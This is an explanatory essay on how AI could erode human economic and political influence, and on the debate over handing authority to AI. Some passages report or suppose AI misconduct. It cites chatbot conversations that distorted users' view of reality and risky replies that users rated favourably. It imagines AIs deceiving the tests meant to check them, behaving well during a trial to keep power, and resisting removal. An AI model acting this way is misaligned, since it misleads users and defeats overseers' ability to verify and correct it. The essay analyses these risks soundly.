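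highest hourly pay = computing needed to replace the hour × price of computing = 0.5 × $2 = $1

Smith's doctor fits this rule. An AI needs a fifth of a unit of computing to match an hour of her work, and that fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so her job is safe at $200 an hour. If computing became so plentiful that another unit added only $500 in any use, a fifth of a unit would add only $100, so an hour of her work would be worth at most $100.

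Smith and Restrepo disagree about what would happen to that price. Smith expects a richer society to keep finding more valuable uses for AI, which would make it increasingly wasteful to use AI on lesser tasks. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing settles at a fixed level because, once AI can do all the essential work, each added unit of computing increases output by the same amount. Restrepo also considers a world in which AIs do scientific research. Better technology would then make each unit of computing more productive and raise the most that people could earn, so wages might keep rising for a long time.

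People's pay would still fall behind the rest of the economy. Restrepo shows why AIs and people wouldn't keep dividing the essential jobs between them, as comparative advantage might suggest. Suppose AIs produced all the energy and people grew all the food. Computing power would keep growing but the number of farmers wouldn't, so food would limit economic growth until it became profitable to have AIs grow it too. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. Their pay there would have a ceiling, above which employers would hand that work to AI as well.

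The table shows how wages could stay the same while becoming almost irrelevant. In this hypothetical example, all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing, and each unit earns $2.

| Computing in the economy | Total income | Total wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $400 | $200 | 50% |
| 900 units | $2,000 | $200 | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |

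People could still live well on a small share of an enormous economy. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Employers outside would have to match what people could earn there. The argument fails if AI companies outbid the workers for land or energy the zone needs.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in a *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, are less confident that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose if it became full. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what their work was worth.

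Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* concentrates on land and energy. It uses a standard formula:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c, where a + b + c = 1

With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, output rises only 63-fold if AIs multiply labour and capital by 100 while land stays fixed. Output per worker, human or AI, then falls by 37%, and so does pay. Technology would have to become almost 60% more productive to keep wages level.

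Technology might improve by much more than that, but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, wages could fall towards the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. The essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Those odds depend heavily on how much AI speeds up growth, because the calculation shows that growth has a limit but doesn't show that people will reach it this century.

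Smith accepts that land and energy are the weak point, and would limit data centres' use of both. He also doubts that AI companies could turn all the world's energy into computing, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If chips stayed scarce for reasons other than energy, people's work would stay valuable for longer.

People could earn good wages during the transition and still lose influence later. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that AI takes over those that require the least first. In their model, wages rise at first because the remaining work needs people and people are scarce. Past a certain level of automation, workers are no longer scarce and their pay falls steeply. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting might therefore act very late.

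The drop could be gradual or sudden, depending on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and software is the limit, workers take a pay cut as soon as AI can do the last of their protected tasks.

### Could people live on what they own?

Nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers. People own them now, so a population without jobs might live on dividends. But most people own few shares, and the wealth gap between them and large shareholders would grow.

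In the past, capital and labour needed each other. A hundred hammers are worth little without people to use them, so workers gained when owners bought more hammers. This limited inequality. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to remove that limit. Suppose two families each invest $100,000 at 20% a year. After 30 years, the family that spends half its returns has about $1.7 million, while the one that spends a tenth has about $14 million. A third family that began with no savings and can't earn wages still has nothing.

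Trammell and Patel think that little except a worldwide progressive tax on capital could stop extreme inequality. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes both this and their prediction that labour's share of income will go to zero. Who is right depends partly on how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. If a data centre has to replace its chips every five years, its owners have much less to spend or reinvest than it earns.

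Ownership also helps only while others respect it. A retired teacher with shares in an AI company relies on its managers not to issue themselves so many new shares that hers become worthless. She relies on a court to stop them if they try, and on a government not to take the dividends. If AIs did the work of the managers, the court and the government, she would have nothing that any of these institutions needed. AIs might have reason to protect property in general, but they could also protect one another's property and take hers.

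Kulveit and colleagues mention the AI researcher Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy lost power even though it owned the capital of its day. Industry made manufacturers and their workers more important than landlords. Both groups won the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. Many aristocrats kept their estates, so their property was better protected than their political power.

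People would be safer if ownership were widespread before wages lost their importance. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Alaska has similarly paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Such a dividend doesn't depend on anyone's skill as an investor, but a legislature can cut it.

### Who would pay the taxes?

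A government would need revenue to pay such dividends. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, expects the present tax system to cope. It argues that most workers who lose their jobs to AI will find new ones, as workers did after earlier inventions, and advises against redesigning taxes around a collapse in wages. It also built a simple model of how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue fell too.

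Revenue could hold up, however, while governments came to depend much less on workers. Suppose workers receive 60% of a national income of 100 and pay tax at 25%, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%. If AI then doubled national income and cut the workers' share to 20%, the government would collect more money from different people:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
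| Tax from workers | 15 | 10 |
| Tax from owners of capital | 6 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 34 |
| Workers' part of the revenue | 71% | 29% |

The government could afford better schools than before, but would lose less revenue if it let them decline.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, think the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. Governments could first tax what people consume, which would raise money whether people lived on wages or dividends. This would stop working if AI systems came to absorb most resources, because people's consumption would then be a small part of the economy. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing those systems directly and treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem. Taxing AI heavily now would leave a smaller AI economy to tax later, just as overfishing this year leaves fewer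 fish for the next. The best rate depends on how much people value the future relative to the present.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax soon, because they may lose interest in ordinary citizens once AI companies provide most of their revenue.

### Would AI states resemble oil states?

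The token-tax paper supports this fear by arguing that a government funded by oil has no incentive to look after its people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens have free healthcare and pay no tax on their wages. But they can't vote the king out, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about citizens' lack of power than about poverty.

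Researchers disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian government. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even allowing for differences in income. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Many oil states were autocracies before they found oil. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered large reserves in 1969, and it still is. It saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund.

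Norway's example is encouraging because AI is spreading through many countries that already have elections, courts and a free press. But AI income would go first to private companies, whereas many oil states own their oil. A government would have to collect its share from those companies, and might listen to them more than to voters.

In another way, the comparison with oil states is too hopeful. Even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and many of them have relatives among the poor. A state with capable AI might need hardly anyone. No oil state has been in that position, so we can't learn from them how a government behaves when it needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their obedience.

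### Culture and personal judgement

Disempowerment could begin with what people believe and want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point to a spiral of disempowerment, because it is where people form the values they bring to politics and business. It says that social media recommendation systems have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the only work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to have measured much of what the paper describes.

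Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on a narrower question. The four researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give someone a false picture of reality, replace the person's own value judgements, or lead to actions that went against the person's values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, since a driver who uses satnav and can't find their way by the stars still gets where they want to go.

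| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of a false picture of reality | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk to value judgements, or to actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false picture of reality | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
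| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude assured users that government agencies or relatives were conspiring against them. Other users sent partners or family members messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use.

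Severe problems were therefore rare, but a rare problem can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality. The true rate of harm may be higher than they detected, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The classifier's ratings were also within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose check because the scale had only four levels.

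Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average, which is more worrying for the long run. A company that trained its AI to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

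These figures concern private lives, so they don't show that people are losing influence over governments or companies. Sharma and colleagues suggest how private reliance on AI and loss of public influence might be connected. Before AIs replace workers, people who work with AI will compete against people who don't. If these human–AI teams win because they are faster and cheaper, even though their work reflects their human members' values poorly, important decisions could gradually stop reflecting what anyone wants while people still appear to be making them. For example, a councillor who sends residents AI-written replies all day may end up committed to policies she never thought about.

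### Why people might keep their influence

Pensioners are some evidence against the theory that institutions serve only those they need. Most pensioners no longer work, but in rich democracies they receive a large part of public spending, and politicians are afraid to cut it because pensioners vote. Younger people also respect pensioners' ownership of their houses and savings. This suggests that a whole population of people who don't work might also do well.

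However, pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. The officials who count their votes and the police who protect their houses are also people. If AIs did those jobs, votes would matter only as long as the AIs, or whoever gave them orders, accepted the results. AIs designed to follow the law could make elections more secure than they are now, because they would refuse to help keep a defeated president in office. So whether people keep their influence depends a great deal on how they design the AIs that enforce the law, and on who can change those AIs later.

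Loyal AIs might also help people notice the danger in time. One objection to the theory that 80,000 Hours lists is that if people avoid the other risks of AI, advanced systems could help them deal with this one. An assistant could warn a union that its members' bargaining power would be gone in five years, then help it win them shares in the company while they could still strike. Warnings alone would not remove the pressure in Critch's story, where companies automate because their rivals have. AIs could help those rivals reach an agreement and monitor whether they kept to it, but the companies that gained most from automation would also have loyal AIs, which could help them resist such an agreement.

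Slow adoption would give people more time to act. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. The study estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile in some cases for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. They also point out that chip prices are falling more slowly than they used to, although better algorithms have partly made up for this. The extra time helps only if people use it, and gradual change gives them no obvious moment to do so. A town might put an AI in charge of its planning office without ever voting on it, by not replacing the planners as they retired.

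*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also challenges the gradual story, pointing out that it assumes AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, because AI companies depend on investors, customers, power grids and chip factories in several countries. If millions of people lost their incomes, falling sales or political unrest might halt AI progress while people still had the power to change course. Such a crisis would be painful, and the government that followed might be no more democratic.

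Some elites have also survived long after they stopped being useful. Hereditary peers sat in the House of Lords by right until 1999, although Britain hadn't needed barons to raise armies for centuries. Europe's remaining royal families still live in palaces. The people who took power from these elites had little to gain by taking their wealth too, and a general attack on old property would have made new fortunes less safe.

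Most of these elites kept their comfortable lives and ceremonial roles but lost the power to make decisions. The British monarch can still formally refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. Humanity could end up in a similar position, with the legal right to overrule AIs but no practical ability to do so. Aristocrats lost power to other people, who also needed food and clean air. AIs might not share those needs, so humanity's comfort would be less secure.

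### What would show who is right?

Several measurements could help to decide between the two sides.

| What to measure | Would suggest that people are losing influence | Would suggest that they are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | It falls for many years in most countries | It holds steady while AI takes over more tasks |
| Pay for work that AI can do | It follows the price of computing downwards | It rises with the rest of the economy |
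| Ownership of AI companies | The richest own a growing share | Pensions and public funds give most people a growing share |
| Public services | They get worse as governments rely less on workers' taxes | They improve even though governments rely less on workers' taxes |
| Laws that voters want and AI companies oppose | Governments stop passing or enforcing them | Governments still enforce them, even at some cost to growth |
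| Attempts to return decisions to people | Institutions can't find the staff or can't afford it | Institutions do it at a bearable cost |
| Harmful dependence on chatbots | Severe cases rise in random samples from several companies | Severe cases become rarer as use grows |

The economic measures are easier to collect but less informative about power. Workers' share of income could fall a long way in a country where everyone received a generous dividend and elections still changed policy. Rising wages would not be very reassuring either, if Korinek and Suh are right that wages can climb until shortly before they collapse. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Trammell discusses measuring whether capital is becoming self-replicating. If building more factories, chips and power stations took less and less human work, that could be a sign that workers were about to lose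 their bargaining power, even while they were still well paid.

The best evidence would come from a country where most government revenue no longer depended on people's work, and where AIs did much of the policing and administration. If its voters could still close a profitable data centre to protect a river, Kulveit and colleagues would have overestimated how much influence depends on being needed. If voters repeatedly passed such measures but the data centres stayed open, their authority would be only formal.

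## Should people keep the last word or hand it to AI?

In late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that people should keep the last word over AI. Many AI researchers expect people to hand it to AI anyway, and some would welcome that. A third group thinks no known arrangement would be stable and that nobody should build superintelligence, at least for many years. People have good reason to keep the last word for now, because nobody can verify that an AI is benevolent and a mistake might be permanent. But defenders of human authority haven't shown how it would survive competition from companies and countries that give it up.

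### Five forms of handover

Handing control to AI would be a deliberate choice, unlike a gradual loss of influence that nobody intends. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes this idea from successionism, the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at people's expense. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Handoverism puts human interests first, but holds that well-designed AIs might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds this view plausible.

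Alexander's five forms of handover are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. They range from an AI that steps in only at the limits to one that arranges the world.

The first name refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. For decades, Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of his principles. Politicians ran the country, but the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 when it thought they had gone too far. An AI in the army's role would let people govern themselves until they crossed some line. President Claude and Parliament of Angels are named after familiar institutions. Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else.

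In the last form, which goes furthest, people would ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their values. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favouring this form.

Alexander argues that a state is a service, and that people may automate it as they automate other services. People don't feel less free because lifts no longer need operators. Citizens want safe streets, fair courts and pensions that arrive on time, and most already have no part in the decisions that produce them. If an AI could run the courts better, insisting on human judges might seem odd.

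But people can leave a bank they dislike, while a state can tax and imprison people who never agreed to its terms. Voters also disagree about the state's goals, not just its performance. People on opposite sides of the abortion dispute want different laws, and a more efficient state would not settle their disagreement. An AI that ran the state would have to pick a side or invent a compromise, and the losers would have no future election that they might win.

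In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also deny that artificial general intelligence would lead to a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, an automated state would still need human officials, and the question would be which decisions to leave to them.

Supporters of handing control to AI often compare it to self-driving cars, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, they think refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

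The comparison works for decisions that resemble driving. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, people can count crashes over millions of miles, and a city can reverse its decision and take the cars off the road. An AI could meet the same standard in reading X-rays or routing ambulances, but hardly in deciding whether to sign a peace treaty, because treaties provide so little feedback.

### The case for human authority

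In a Harvard lecture in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were Ball's own. Ball said that people in the industry share this belief because they think the replacement is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

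Ball's evidence that this outcome is not inevitable is that it has been slow to arrive. Five or ten years ago, a believer in its inevitability who heard today's AI described would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. This is a fair point against confident forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since wages and jobs could hold up until shortly before people lost their bargaining power, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

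Ball also complains that the industry has no positive vision of future institutions. Ball thinks people could use AI to expand their own abilities and stay in charge of companies and governments, but concedes that they may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects to handing AI the last word even if the handover goes well and humanity lives comfortably in a civilisation whose direction it no longer chooses. Teslo can't see what democracy would mean there, at what point most of humanity would have consented to the handover, how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, or how people would remain useful to one another.

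One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that they didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. They feared extinction more than AI rule. People resigned in this way expect handover without defending it, and a workable plan for human control would give them an alternative. Someone who agrees with Alexander might still choose handover after seeing such a plan.

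Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is a rough impression from conversations during a few weeks in one city. It also counts both people who want a handover and people who only expect one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more political argument in November. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a dictatorship would not be justified even if a dictator could decide faster than a parliament.

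This principle would rule out an AI taking power on the grounds that it governed well. Its implications are less clear if voters chose the handover. A parliament could follow every proper procedure and still pass a law that left later parliaments with nothing to decide. Amodei's appeal to self-determination suggests that such a law would be wrong. If so, democratic approval can't be the only test.

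### What Anthropic's leaders believe

Amodei was responding to a report by Madison Mills in Axios on 25 November. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also described an old company slide, which had emerged in a lawsuit, that summed up a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

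Mills collected several remarks in which Amodei discussed handing decisions to AI. In February 2026, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he considered an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well than AI would.

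Amodei called it absurd to suggest that people should surrender their free will to AI. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Automating such tasks could save many lives. Even there, Amodei would sometimes slow down or stop, for example if AI systems were developing more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by the reporting that Amodei disputed.

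Some readers did not accept the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address the earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

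In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found instead that the denial matched everything Amodei had said in public. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has also rejected the silent consensus.

Most of this evidence is mutually consistent. Amodei can oppose rule by AI while some of the company's staff expect it, and Mills never claimed that all of them did. The 2024 essay is the hardest to reconcile with the distinction between governing and tasks, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered it as one possible future economy, not a plan.

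The distinction is also hard to apply one task at a time. Suppose a city lets AI set bus routes, then school places, then the order in which police answer calls. Each task has a measurable result, and an elected mayor could take any of them back. Together they cover much of what the city government does, though nobody has decided that AI should govern the city.

The table shows how other leaders' positions compare with Amodei's.

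| Person | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Opposes rule by AI, but would automate many whole tasks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Calls a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Says people should not accept a handover of society to AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Agreed with Amodei's reply to Axios |
| Elon Musk | Expects people to become "like pet Labradors", but supports linking brains to computers so that people keep up |

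Except for Musk, they disagree less than the headlines suggested. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed. They also have money at stake. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before, and its competitors gain if customers and voters think it wants machines to rule.

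AI companies' actions may be more informative than their leaders' statements. Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and it speeds up the development of the next model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to require each company to report how much of its AI development it has automated. These reports would show whether people still direct that development in practice.

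### Delay, or never building it

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies know handover is unpopular and have nothing better to offer. The alternatives all seem to involve something worse or to fail under pressure. The only plan Mowshowitz considers better than handover is not to build superintelligence.

One alternative, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is for people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. AIs that share human values would have to stay ahead of those that don't, and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak admits that people will lose control on the present path. His plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

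The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has opposed building superintelligence for longer than most. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban on building it, and they think it is too early to choose between human authority and handover to AI because developers can't yet build an AI that would respect either choice.

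*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends but does not predict. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

During the delay, many people use AIs of roughly human ability for years, which gives researchers time to study them. AI research is open for others to inspect. To deter cheating, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy the computing power of any side that breaks the deal. The group also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, that freezes AI capabilities.

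Plan A still ends in a handoff. By 2040 the AIs are supposed to be good enough at philosophy to help settle questions that people never have, such as exactly what counts as torture. In the epilogue, everyone gets a claim to a share of outer space, under rules that forbid slavery and torture. The group accepts that making AIs this wise may be very difficult. Although *AI 2040* also calls for ten more years of human control, Teslo therefore treats it as the most concrete account of a handoff.

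### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a compromise on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. They could raise this limit in steps, but only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next step. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

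An agreement like this needs a number that every company can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Perplexity is

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

where "typical" means the geometric mean. If the model typically gives the correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might give the correct word 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. A limit would therefore be a minimum, and a company whose model fell below it would have to show better safeguards before going further.

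Perplexity has several advantages. A company can calculate it early in training, before the model can do anything dangerous, and it tends to improve smoothly as models grow. Inspectors would not need to agree on what counts as good negotiation or good science.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for success.

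The persuasion experiments described earlier support the first objection. Models became more persuasive after post-training or when a second model chose their replies. Neither change requires better prediction of ordinary text, so a perplexity limit might not detect either.

A company might easily game a perplexity test by mixing its model's predictions half and half with random guesses. Perplexity would rise from 4 to about 8, because the correct word would get half as much probability. But the word ranked most likely would stay the same at every step, so an agent that always chose that word would act exactly as before. Inspectors could forbid this trick if they had access to the original model, but the companies would know many others.

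The third objection, which follows from the first, is that a company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and instead use reinforcement learning to make the model better at winning negotiations or running a business. The limit would then encourage the kind of training that teaches a model to pursue goals, and the official number would not change.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how far AI exceeds people at the abilities that matter for governing it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3, though that model could not have run a shop or won a debate. A useful limit would probably combine perplexity with direct tests of persuasion, planning and AI research, even though those tests would be slower and easier to dispute.

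### Could people verify benevolence?

Alexander's godlike AI takes charge only after people have determined that it is aligned. If half of all candidate AIs are trustworthy and every trustworthy one passes people's tests, the chance that an AI that passes is trustworthy depends on how often untrustworthy ones pass too.

| Chance that an untrustworthy AI passes | Chance that an AI that passed is trustworthy |
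|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

An AI with superhuman social ability would know what its examiners hoped to see, so it might belong in the last row, where the tests reveal almost nothing. More tests help only if they catch different kinds of deception. Even in simple games, weaker overseers have had trouble supervising stronger models.

The long period in *AI 2040* is a better test than an examination, because millions of people using similar AIs for years would probably expose some of the AIs' faults. But those AIs would be about as capable as people, and the ones that took over would be far more capable. Good behavior in the first group might not carry over to the second, just as an official who is honest with a small budget may behave differently as a dictator.

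Keeping people in charge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A government that took advice from a superhuman AI but made its own decisions would still have to know whether the advice was honest. But it could compare several advisers, try a policy in one region and stop if it failed. An error in one AI would be less likely to affect every decision at once.

To enforce a ban, inspectors would have to find large computing centres, which use a great deal of electricity and need chips that few factories can make. This is difficult, but it doesn't require judging an AI's motives and is much closer to what arms inspectors already do. It would get harder if developers found ways to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

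### Who would have to consent?

Alexander writes of people determining an AI's alignment to "our own satisfaction", and it matters who "we" are. The staff of one company might be satisfied before anyone else has heard of the system. According to Williams, the public strongly opposes handover, so the people most likely to carry it out are also unusually likely to approve of it.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the objection to building AI as well as to being ruled by it. Companies are racing to make machines that can replace people, and nobody voted for this. Lovely thinks voters would refuse if asked. Promising democratic control of the finished machines would then come too late, because companies would already have made the most important decision without the public.

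*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments. An assembly could hear evidence for months, which most voters have no time to do. But because it would be independent, no government would have to obey it, and it would depend on public pressure to get its decisions carried out.

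If people voted for a handover by 55% to 45% after AI systems had become highly persuasive, nobody could tell whether the voters had been convinced or manipulated. Societies could reduce this risk by voting before AIs become that persuasive, keeping AIs out of the campaign and requiring a second vote some years later to confirm the result. Even then, people born after the vote would have to live with the result.

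Delaying superintelligence would also impose a decision on people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with a fatal disease, for example, might want superintelligence next year because it could find a cure. *AI 2040* also depends on an agreement between two governments, though it would affect everyone. Still, most people would be alive during a delay and able to change the policy, whereas they couldn't reverse a permanent handover to AI.

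### Could people undo it?

Whether a decision can be reversed can matter more than how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a decade is worth 60 under human government, 100 under a benevolent AI, and 0 under a bad one, and people are choosing for the next ten decades.

A permanent handover is worth making only if the AI has more than a 60% chance of being benevolent. If people could recognise and remove a bad AI after one decade, they would lose 60 in that decade and get 60 in each of the remaining nine, so the required chance would fall to about 13%.

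If a decade under a bad AI were worth −1,000 because it might kill or enslave people, a permanent handover would be justified only if the chance that the AI was good were above 96%. People would need nearly as much confidence to start a trial if it could do harm that no later decade would make up for. An AI trying to stay in power would behave well during the trial. Being able to reverse the handover therefore helps only if people can detect the problem and the AI can't stop them from acting.

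Among Alexander's five forms, the AI that steps in only at the limits looks easiest to reverse, because people would still run the day-to-day government and keep their skills. Turkey's experience is mildly encouraging, since its generals returned power to civilians after both coups and later elected governments took away most of the army's political role. But the generals grew old and had to rely on soldiers who might refuse orders. An AI guardian might have neither weakness, and it might treat any attempt to remove it as a breach of the limits it guards.

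People could reverse the godlike form only if the AI allowed it. A benevolent AI would, almost by definition, give power back when people asked, but that gives them no protection if they were wrong to think the AI benevolent.

People can also find it hard to recover their authority if they stop exercising it. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will still understand finance, politics or science within 5 to 20 years. Governments could guard against this by having people make some decisions even where AI does better, much as pilots practise landing without the autopilot.

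A delay is the easiest of these choices to undo, since governments can lift a ban, but some of its terms might be permanent. If those terms included open research, a discovery that turned out to be dangerous could not become secret again. If chip factories kept expanding during a freeze on AI, developers would have far more computing power when it ended, and progress might then be much faster than if there had been no freeze. A freeze would be safer if it limited chips as well as models.

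### Does competition punish those who keep people in charge?

Competition is the most serious difficulty for Ball and Amodei. Ball accepts that successful AI companies could overturn the case for human authority. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons follows the same logic, because a democracy that wanted a person to approve every shot might feel it couldn't insist on that against a faster enemy. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", as saying that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but betting on the machines has been the best predictor of success for decades.

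People also have to keep the last word in many places at once. Suppose five companies can each build a superhuman AI, and each has a 20% chance of handing the AI control over something vital in the next ten years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. Pressure from the first company to do it would then make its rivals more likely to follow. A law covering all five could prevent this, but it would not bind a sixth company in another country.

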